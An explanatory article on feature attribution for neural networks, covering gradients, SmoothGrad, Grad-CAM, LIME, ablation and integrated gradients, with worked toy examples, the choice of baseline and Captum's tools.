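# Feature attribution: how relevance scores explain single model predictions, and how Captum Insights displayed them

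## What a relevance score is

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a trained machine-learning model. They assign a numerical score to each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, each word of a sentence or each column of a table. The score represents that part's contribution to the prediction, and it is usually positive if the part raised the output and negative if the part lowered it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from engineering, in which a neural network predicted that a concrete mix would be weak. According to the scores, a low cement content and a young age lowered the predicted strength, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset this.

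Engineers want such scores for debugging. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) scored the atoms of molecules in a chemistry network and noticed that several atoms of one molecule had identical scores although they had different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the network's architecture. Scientists want the scores in the hope that a model has found a pattern they had missed in their data. People turned down by a model want reasons. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a customer refused a phone contract worth €10 a month must be able to understand which personal data went into the automated credit assessment and how (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The ruling does not prescribe relevance scores, but the court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data.

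### Models, features and targets

For attribution, a trained model is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xd) and returns one or more numbers. Its internal settings, the weights, are fixed. A *feature* is a part of the input that receives its own score. The user decides how large each part is. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if every pixel gets a score, and perhaps fifty if the user first divides it into segments. Samek and colleagues add the condition that the reader of the scores must understand the features. A feature such as "superplasticizer", unlike "cement", means something only to a specialist.

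Most classifiers return one number per class, so the user must choose one number to explain, called the *target*. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the *logit*, a class score before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The choice between logit and probability matters because probabilities over all classes add up to 1. A patch of pixels can therefore raise the probability of "cat" by lowering the score for "dog", without changing the logit for "cat".

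The *attribution* is the resulting list of scores, one per feature. In the formal definition that Sundararajan and colleagues use, it also depends on a second input, the *baseline*, which represents the absence of the features. They justify including a baseline by arguing that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. For an image, the baseline might be a black picture of the same size.

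In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give "relevance" and "contribution" as other names for an attribution score. "Relevance" is the usual word for methods that pass the output back through the layers. A *heat map* is the image that software makes by arranging the scores in the shape of the input image and colouring them, often red for positive and blue for negative. For text, the equivalent is a sentence with highlighted words. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) warn in *Explainable Deep Learning*, a guide for newcomers, that practitioners can read the same heat map differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it.

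### One prediction or the whole model

An attribution is a *local* explanation, which concerns one input and the output for that input. A *global* explanation describes the model on average. *VARSHAP* (2025), a paper that proposes a new local method, likewise distinguishes global explanations, which give each feature one score for the whole model, from local explanations, which give each feature one score per output. Practitioners often build global scores from local ones. According to *φ-Table* (2025), a paper on global explanations, a common method is to average the absolute values of the local scores over many examples and rank the features by the result. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it loses the direction of the effect.

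A feature's average importance can differ greatly from its importance to a single prediction. Suppose a lender's model uses past bankruptcies, and one applicant in five hundred has one. Bankruptcy may rank near the bottom when importance is averaged over all applicants, yet it may account for nearly all of that one applicant's refusal.

Most attribution methods need only the single example being explained. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* mention one exception, feature permutation, which needs more than one example because it shuffles a feature's values among the examples in a batch and measures how the output changes. Captum is an open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework. Its viewer, Captum Insights, which has since been retired, displayed the scores as pictures.

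### Layers, slopes and the backward pass

A deep neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), max(a, 0), which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a nonlinear function, stacking layers would add nothing, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step.

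The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases very slightly and the others stay fixed. *Backpropagation*, the standard way of computing the gradient, works back from the output layer by layer, multiplying the slopes along each path to a feature and adding up the products. One forward pass and one backward pass give the slopes for all features, however many there are. Training uses the same procedure to determine how to adjust the weights, while attribution keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the input.

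### Where the division is easy

For some models there is nothing to argue about. Ancona and colleagues imagine a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 · x1 + 10 · x2

Someone puts $100,000 into the first investment, x1, and $1,000 into the second, x2. The model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from x1 and $10,000 from x2. Each score is the input's weight times its value. It is hard to see another reasonable split, because what a dollar in one investment earns does not depend on the other. The weights alone, 1.05 for x1 and 10 for x2, would rank the two the other way round. They are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but not for explaining where the $115,000 came from.

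With a baseline x′ other than zero, the score of feature i becomes its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value, wi · (xi − x′i). Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, call this the canonical definition for linear models. These scores add up exactly to the model's output minus its output at the baseline, a property called *completeness*. Writers on relevance propagation call it conservation, and game theorists call it efficiency.

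Even here, the ranking of the features can depend on the baseline. US law requires lenders to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons, and many lenders use scorecards, which add up points for each factor. In *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender may list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 30 for length of residence, people who just passed average 25 and 45, and all applicants average 40 and 48. Against the first baseline, the shortfalls are 5 and 15, so residence ranks first. Against the second, they are 20 and 18, so income ranks first.

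Ancona and colleagues proved, though, that once the baseline is fixed, the five methods they compared all give the same scores on a linear model. Curvature alone doesn't make the right scores unclear either. If the output is a sum of separate terms, f1(x1) + f2(x2), each of any shape, the natural share of a feature is the change in its own term. A method that uses only the slope at the input may get this share wrong, but the error is easy to recognize because the right answer is clear.

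### Where it stops being easy

The trouble starts with *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Butler and colleagues mention a model of bicycle rentals: if wind matters more on some days than on others, depending on the temperature, then the contributions of wind and temperature are tangled up with each other. (This is a matter of how the model behaves. Wind and temperature need not be correlated in the data.)

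The simplest case is the product x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Setting either x1 or x2 to zero lowers the output by 1, so the two separate drops add up to 2, although there is only 1 to divide between the inputs. Sarpong and Commey use this function to show how two attributions can disagree without either being a mistake. With the baseline (0, 0), an even split of ½ and ½ looks reasonable. With the baseline (1, 0), x1 equals its baseline value, so the whole 1 goes to x2.

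The difficulty predates machine learning. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974), by a geneticist, gives the example of two men laying bricks, whose contributions can be measured by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to quantify how much each contributed to an individual event.

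A model has one advantage over a wall, or over the plants and people Lewontin had in mind: anyone with access can run it again with a single feature changed, as often as they like. A question such as "what would the output have been without this feature?" therefore has an exact answer once the baseline is fixed. But there are several such questions, and their answers need not match when features interact. Lewontin's objection therefore seems to hold against the idea of one true split, but to leave room for scores that answer a stated question. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) shows that every method it covers gives each feature some proportion of the effects that features have on their own and some proportion of their joint effects, and that the methods differ in these proportions.

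One option is to leave the joint part undivided. Butler and colleagues partly do this by scoring pairs of features as well as single features. On artificial data with known interactions, their pair scores correctly identified which features act together. A reader who wants one number per feature still needs a rule for dividing the joint part.

### Two sensors and an alarm

An alarm has two sensors and outputs the smaller of their readings, min(x1, x2), so that one faulty sensor cannot set it off alone. When the readings are 1 and 3, the output is 1. At the baseline (0, 0), where both sensors are silent, the output is 0.

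The alarm is also a small neural network. If the readings are never negative, it needs two ReLU units and outputs ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3), the units output 1 and 0, so the alarm outputs 1.

That 1 can be divided between the sensors in more than one way. All of it could go to x1, the lower reading, because the output equals x1 and x2 could rise to 300 without any effect. The two sensors could also share it, since the alarm would have stayed at zero if x2 had read zero. Completeness allows both (1, 0) and (½, ½), because it only requires the shares to add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, observed that two well-founded methods divide the 1 differently and found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of the results.

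Behind the methods stand four different questions about a case like this.

- What does a small change do? Nudge one reading and see how fast the output moves. The gradient gives the answer.
- What does removal do? Put one reading back to its baseline value and measure the drop, which is called *ablation*, or raise all the readings gradually from the baseline and keep account of the slopes on the way, as in integrated gradients.
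- How does the output divide when it passes back through the layers? Relevance propagation begins with the 1 at the output and splits it among the units below, layer by layer, down to the sensors.
- What is a fair share? Shapley values, which come from game theory, treat the sensors as partners who have earned the 1 together, and average what each one adds over every order in which they could have joined.

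All four give $105,000 and $10,000 on the investment model with a zero baseline, if we multiply the slope by the amount invested. They do not all agree on the alarm. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) note in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that researchers still have no consensus on what would make an explanation "correct".

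## Sensitivity: how the output responds to small changes

The *sensitivity* of a target f to a feature xi is the slope ∂f/∂xi at the input, which is one entry of the gradient. Backpropagation computes it very efficiently.

Sensitivity differs from contribution. In the investment model, the investment with the steeper slope supplied the smaller part of the capital. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a network that detects cars, where slopes show what would make the image more or less like a car, not what makes it a car. Ancona and colleagues note that slopes are the right tool for constructing adversarial images, in which a minimal change to the original disrupts the prediction.

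The term "saliency" can be confusing because its meaning varies. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, uses "saliency" only for contribution, but the best-known saliency maps show sensitivity.

### Saliency maps

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) already used the gradient of a class probability as an explanation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed gradients for a deep network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They reasoned from the linear case. If the score of a class is S(I) = w · I + b, the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel of the image I matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image I0 a linear function approximates it:

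S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I0

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its slope. A colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest absolute value. Bright spots therefore mark the pixels where a small change would move the class score most.

Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object and tested this in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They turned the maps into boxes and had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from class labels, while the winner had also trained on object positions. The slopes evidently carry some information about where the object is.

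Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this gave clearer relevance maps for photographs. A dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce slopes of opposite sign, although both are evidence for "ball". For handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign is worth keeping.

### Gradient times input

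The simplest way to turn a slope into a contribution is to multiply it by the value of the feature:

Ri = xi · ∂f/∂xi

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as an estimate of how much the output depends on the feature being present instead of at zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the feature's value and zero. With another baseline, xi − x′i replaces xi. A language network receives each word as a list of numbers, so a word's score is the sum of the products for those numbers.

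The products add up to the output for a linear model without a constant. They also do for a ReLU network whose units have no added constants, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. With constants, the sum can differ from the output, as the saturation example below shows.

The alarm from the previous section, min(x1, x2), has no constants. At (1, 3) its output equals x1, and it still does after any small change to either reading. The slope is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so the gradient is (1, 0). Backpropagation through the two units gives the same result. ReLU(x1) is on and passes a slope of 1 back to x1, while ReLU(x1 − x2) is off because its input is −2, so it passes back 0. Multiplying the gradient by the readings 1 and 3 gives (1, 0) again. Gradient and gradient times input agree here only because the lower reading is 1. At (2, 3) the gradient is still (1, 0), but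 gradient times input is (2, 0).

When an image's slopes are multiplied by its pixel values, a black pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, however steep its slope. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if a network correctly recognizes a black ball, the map would never highlight the ball. Multiplying by the input also copies edges from the photograph into the map, even where the slopes have no edge, so a sharper map is weak evidence of a better one.

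### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look like scattered dots. To look for the cause, Smilkov and colleagues changed an image gradually, by too little for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Samek and colleagues show a similar effect in successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, where the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself.

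SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with fresh random noise ε of standard deviation σ:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σk ∇f(x + εk)

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and averaging more than 50 copies brought little further change. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, since they had no correct map to compare with. Their evidence therefore shows that people find the averaged maps more coherent, not that the maps match the model more closely. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) traces the scatter to the network's architecture and the sharpness of the function it computes. If that is right, the scatter accurately reflects how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, while the averaged maps describe its response to somewhat larger ones.

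For the alarm, a little noise leaves the scores at (1, 0). With σ = 1, x1 remains the lower reading in 92% of the copies, and the scores become (0.92, 0.08). But noise this large also makes x1 negative in 16% of the copies, which no real sensor would report. The formula min(x1, x2) and the two-unit network agree on all real readings but differ on negative ones, so SmoothGrad gives (0.76, 0.08) for the network. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes this problem for images, where noisy copies that fall outside the valid range of pixel values add extra noise to the map.

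### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, takes slopes at a late layer of an image network instead of at the pixels. Such a layer consists of many detectors, and each detector k produces a coarse grid Ak of responses, with one number per region of the image. Grad-CAM averages the slopes of the class score over each grid to get one weight αk per detector. It then adds up the weighted grids and drops negative values:

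heat map = ReLU(Σk αk · Ak)

In the main examples from Selvaraju and colleagues, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. The enlarged map shows roughly where the evidence for a class lies, but no fine detail. When they used these maps to draw boxes around objects, the error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for saliency maps of the same network.

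### LIME: fitting a line to nearby cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, do without gradients altogether. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), only needs to run the model, so it also works on models that have no useful slopes, such as decision trees. The features are parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of similar pixels. LIME switches random sets of them off, by removing words or greying out patches, and records the model's output for each altered copy z. It then fits a linear model g to these outputs by choosing the weights that minimize

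Σz πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are on. D is a distance, and πx makes copies count for more the closer they are to the original. The weights of g are the scores. To keep the explanation short, LIME first picks a fixed number K of features and fits weights only for those.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Among the highest-scoring words in one post were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Despite its high accuracy, the classifier would fail on posts from anywhere else.

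LIME's neighbourhood is much wider than the gradient's. Each sensor can be on or off, so there are four possible copies of the alarm's input. If "off" means a reading of zero, the output is 1 when both sensors are on and 0 in the other three cases. The sensors play identical roles, so they must get equal scores, which are ½ each if the fit includes a constant and counts all four cases equally. The gradient gave (1, 0) because it measures the effect of small changes in the readings, whereas LIME removes whole sensors.

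LIME cannot explain some kinds of model behaviour. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no set of patches explains the label. If the model curves strongly even near the input, no linear fit will be faithful, though the software can report how poor the fit is. The scores also depend on which copies LIME happens to draw, which is one reason *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking their uncertainty. Drawing more copies helps but takes longer. In 2016, explaining one prediction with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

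### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU unit to argue that gradients are unfit for attribution:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function equals x when x is below 1, and 1 otherwise. As the input goes from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is 0, so gradient times input is 2 · 0 = 0. The function has *saturated*, meaning that increasing the feature further doesn't change the output.

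Their argument is that only x differs between the baseline and the input, so nothing else can account for the rise, and a score of 0 must be wrong. They made this into an axiom. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. (They call the axiom "Sensitivity", although sensitivity in the sense of a slope is what violates it.)

The problem also occurs outside toy functions. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognize DNA sequences that contain both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. Gradient times input missed GATA. Their method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity at a baseline, found both patterns.

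Defenders of the gradient can reply that 0 correctly measures the effect of a small change in x, which is a different quantity from x's contribution. Suppose x is an applicant's income and the model's output stops rising once income reaches 1. A small raise would not help an applicant whose income is 2. Ancona and colleagues make this distinction, treating slopes and contributions as solutions to two separate tasks. The reply seems right for the plain gradient, but not for gradient times input, which is meant to measure a contribution and gives 0 here when the contribution of x is 1. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slopes along the path from the baseline to the input.

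### Logit or probability

A slope also depends on which number the user differentiates. Simonyan and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues used logits, while LIME explains probabilities. A classifier usually converts its logits f1, f2, … into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

pi = exp(fi) / Σj exp(fj)

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) adds the same function g(x) to every logit, where g can be any differentiable function. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g.

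A classifier might have the logits 2x1 for "cat" and x2 for "dog". Adding 100x3 to both, where x3 is a corner pixel, doesn't change any probability, but it changes the gradient of the "cat" logit from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 100), so a saliency map would show a bright corner. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes such a change to a real image classifier. Grad-CAM maps based on logits then highlighted the upper left corner, while maps based on probabilities did not change. The problem can also affect networks that nobody has tampered with, because the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't constrain the shared part of the logits.

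Probabilities have their own drawback, saturation. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the logits. At p = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001, so the slope of a very confident prediction is almost zero. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore keep the logits but subtract the average over all classes from each class's weights, which removes whatever the classes share. Using the difference between two logits, "cat" minus "dog", also avoids both problems, but it explains only why the network favours a cat over a dog.

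Logit gradients can be arbitrary, so it is puzzling that they often trace the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. Its gradient would then show which changes make a picture of a cat more typical, whether or not the classifier relies on them. They tested this on small photographs in 100 classes by training some networks to model typical images better and one to model them worse. Then they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with an average colour and measured how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the networks that modelled images better identified dispensable pixels more reliably. Even for an ordinarily trained network, they did this better than the network's own gradients. This fits the suspicion that a good-looking map can reflect what cats look like more than how a given network decides. Srinivas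 and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

### When a gradient is informative

Slopes can still be untrustworthy after switching to probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a small, rapid ripple, ε · sin(mx), to a classifier's measured error. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000,000, the error changes by at most 0.001, but the slope can change by as much as 1,000.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove theorems about this worry for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction alone reveals. Whether it is informative depends on what the user already knows about the model. If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient and one prediction determine it completely. If the user knows only that it is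 linear apart from tiny wiggles, the gradient is uninformative. The proof bends any such function in a tiny region around the input to give it any desired slope there, without changing its predictions on any finite sample of other inputs.

Gradients become informative when there are limits on both how steep the function can be and how fast its slope can change. A limit on steepness alone does not help, because the slope could still jump around within that limit. Günther and colleagues see a connection with image networks trained to resist small disturbances, whose gradients people often find easier to interpret than those of ordinary networks.

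The negative results concern what a user can rule out, and they do not show that any particular trained network behaves so wildly. But the fluctuating gradients that Smilkov and colleagues measured suggest that users cannot safely assume ordinary image networks are smooth either. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is also informative if it is known to be stable around the input. An engineer can compute the gradient at several nearby inputs and compare the results before averaging them. A few such checks cannot prove that the gradient is stable, but a wide spread is reason enough not to rely on the map.

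## Absence: removing a feature, and integrated gradients

A feature's contribution is the difference its presence makes, but most models cannot run with part of their input missing. To remove a feature, the user has to replace its value with a baseline value.

An absent feature is usually represented by zero, but zero can itself be informative. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. This model would treat a blood sugar level of 0 as a sign of mortal danger rather than as a missing measurement.

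### Ablation and occlusion

Ablation replaces one feature at a time and records how far the output drops:

Ai = f(x) − f(x with x′i in place of xi)

At (1, 3), the alarm outputs min(1, 3) = 1. With the baseline (0, 0), silencing x1 gives min(0, 3) = 0, and silencing x2 gives min(1, 0) = 0. The output falls by 1 each time, so the scores are (1, 1). As with the product x1 · x2, the separate drops add up to more than the output, here 2 rather than 1. Each score is the correct drop when that sensor alone goes silent, but the two scores are not shares of the output.

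Ablation can also give features too little credit. Suppose a different alarm outputs the larger of its two sensor readings, and both sensors read 1. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0, even though their readings set off the alarm. Photographs have a lot of this redundancy. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that a pixel's neighbours reveal much of its value, however one removes it.

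Removing features in groups helps. With Captum's *Feature Ablation*, a user can replace a whole segment of an image at once, and every pixel in the segment receives the full change in the output. These scores are not meant to be added up, since the alarm's two sensors would each score 1 if they formed one group. Occlusion slides a rectangular patch over the image and replaces what it covers with the baseline. In Captum, a pixel covered by several patch positions gets the average of the changes. With a patch one feature wide, occlusion is the same as ablating one feature at a time, and the alarm's scores are again (1, 1).

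### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a method that moves all the features together. It starts at the baseline, goes to the input in a straight line, and keeps account of how much each feature's movement changes the output along the way. At stage α, which runs from 0 to 1, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). During a tiny step dα, feature i moves by (xi − x′i) dα, and this changes the output by the slope times that distance. Adding up the steps gives the *integrated gradient* of feature i:

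IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The score is the change in the feature times the output's average slope with respect to that feature along the path. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where gradient times input gave 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, so the score is 2 · ½ = 1, which equals the function's total increase along the path.

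For the alarm, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) consists of the points (α, 3α). The first reading is lower along the whole path, so the slope is 1 for the first reading and 0 for the second. The scores are 1 · 1 = 1 and 3 · 0 = 0.

These scores add up to the output, and they do so in general. Let g(α) be the output at stage α. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the sum of the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Hence

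Σi IGi = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness, and it lets a user add scores over groups of features. For example, in one molecule that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the network's prediction, and all other pairs for −3%.

The proof of completeness has to allow for ReLU networks, which have corners where the slope does not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the function is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) argue that this assumption is too weak. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere. They prove completeness for functions of limited steepness that have a slope at almost every point of the path.

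Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail. If both sensors read 1, the path from (0, 0) runs along the line x1 = x2, where the alarm has a corner, and the integral is undefined. PyTorch returns scores anyway, because it treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0. The scores for the two-unit network are then (1, 0), although both sensors have the same reading and role.

The scores jump close to that line. At (1, 1.01) they are (1, 0), and at (1, 0.99) they are (0, 0.99), although the output barely changes. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) show that ReLU networks allow such jumps in general, and prove that when a model's slopes change only gradually, its integrated gradients do too.

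### The numerical sum and the convergence delta

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the path:

IGi ≈ (xi − x′i) · (1/m) · Σk ∂f/∂xi (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. For a translation network, which is highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000. The defaults on Captum's *Integrated Gradients* reference page are 50 points, a baseline of zero, and Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the points unevenly to improve accuracy for a given number of points.

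Completeness provides a check on the result. On request, Captum also returns the *convergence delta*:

delta = Σi IGi − (f(x) − f(x′))

The delta would be zero if the integrals were exact. The tutorial version of Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses the function ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at (3, 1), where the output is 1, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, and the delta is about 0.00001. If the delta is large, using more points should reduce it.

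A small delta shows only that the total is about right. Errors in different features' scores can cancel out, and a badly chosen baseline can produce as small a delta as a good one.

### Axioms and uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms because they distrusted experiments. In every test they could think of, a bad result could be the fault of the attribution method, of the model, or of the odd inputs that the test created. Besides completeness, they relied on these properties:

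- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores. Integrated gradients have this property because they depend only on the function's slopes. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT lack it.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output scores 0.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
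- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have the same value and the same baseline, they receive the same score.

Ablation has all four of these properties, so completeness is what rules it out.

Many methods remain, including *path methods*, which integrate the slopes along some path, straight or not, from the baseline to the input. If x2 rises to 3 first and x1 follows, the alarm's output changes only while x1 is rising, so the scores are (1, 0). In the opposite order they are (0, 1). The average over both orders is the Shapley answer, ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity, and that integrated gradients are the only path method that preserves symmetry. Both claims were false as stated, but later work repaired them.

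The first claim rests on a theorem by Friedman (2004) about dividing the cost of a project among the people who use it, where more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its scores must be able to go negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this difference allows methods whose paths double back. In the alarm example, suppose x1 rises to 2, then x2 rises to 3, and then x1 falls back to 1. The output climbs to 2 while x2 rises and drops to 1 while x1 falls, which gives scores of (−1, 2). This method satisfies all four axioms, but it gives x1 a negative score. An average over paths that never double back could not do that, because raising x1 never lowers the alarm's output.

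Lundstrom and colleagues therefore add an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values, no score may be negative. This axiom replaces implementation invariance, which their definition of a method already includes. The methods that satisfy the revised set of axioms are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never move a feature back towards its baseline.

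Lerma and Lucas found that the second claim is flawed because symmetry restricts the path only where two features have the same value and the same baseline. Elsewhere the path may bend. They constructed a method whose path bends, though they called it artificial and saw no reason to prefer it to the straight line. Symmetry doesn't restrict the path for the alarm at (1, 3), because its readings differ.

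Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close the gap with an axiom that scores must stay the same when a user changes a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the model to match. The path must then have the same shape for all inputs and baselines. Among methods that use a single path without detours, only the straight line satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

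Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfy, without assuming that the method uses a path. One set includes proportionality, which requires that, with a zero baseline, each score be proportional to the feature's value if the output depends only on the sum of the features. They admit that this looks less natural for machine learning than for investors who put money into a common fund. Another characterization is based on how scores are divided when features are multiplied. For x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 with a zero baseline, integrated gradients divide the output 100 to 1 between x1 and x2, because x1 enters the product a hundred times and x2 once.

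Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method. Their theorems seem most useful as a list of the assumptions a user must accept before being committed to integrated gradients. The theorems all assume the baseline is already chosen, so none of them helps a user choose it.

### A neutral output does not fix the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. The alarm has many such baselines. At (2, 0), for example, one sensor reads 2, the other reads 0, and the output is 0, as it is at (0, 0).

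The path from (2, 0) to (1, 3) consists of the points (2 − α, 3α). On the first half, x2 is the lower reading, so the slopes are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. The readings meet at 1.5 when α = ½. After that x1 is lower, and the slopes are 1 and 0. Each feature therefore has an average slope of ½:

IG1 = (1 − 2) · ½ = −0.5

IG2 = (3 − 0) · ½ = 1.5

The scores still add up to 1, but x1's score has dropped from 1 to below zero, even though the model, the input and the output at the baseline are all unchanged. The score is negative because the alarm's output is lower when the first sensor reads 1 than when it reads 2. With the baseline (1, 0), where the output is also 0, only x2 differs from its baseline, and the scores are (0, 1).

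So a neutral output is not enough to determine the baseline. The point (0, 0) is a suitable choice because it means that both sensors are silent. Sundararajan and colleagues saw this problem and also asked that the baseline carry no signal at all. Otherwise, someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was exactly zero, then use it as the baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant. The heat map would then partly reflect the microscope picture. "No signal" is easy to define for the alarm but much harder to define for a photograph or a patient's record.

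### Black pixels and other image baselines

A black image is the most common baseline for photographs. With this baseline, integrated gradients always give black pixels a score of 0, as gradient times input does, because the factor xi − x′i is zero. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal score 0. With a white baseline, the same happens to white pixels.

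With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels a score of zero. This is consistent with the method, which treats a feature at its baseline value as absent, but a person looking at a black whale would not call its skin absent. Captum has an option to leave out the factor xi − x′i, which can give black pixels nonzero scores. Each score is then an average slope that measures sensitivity, and the scores no longer add up to the output.

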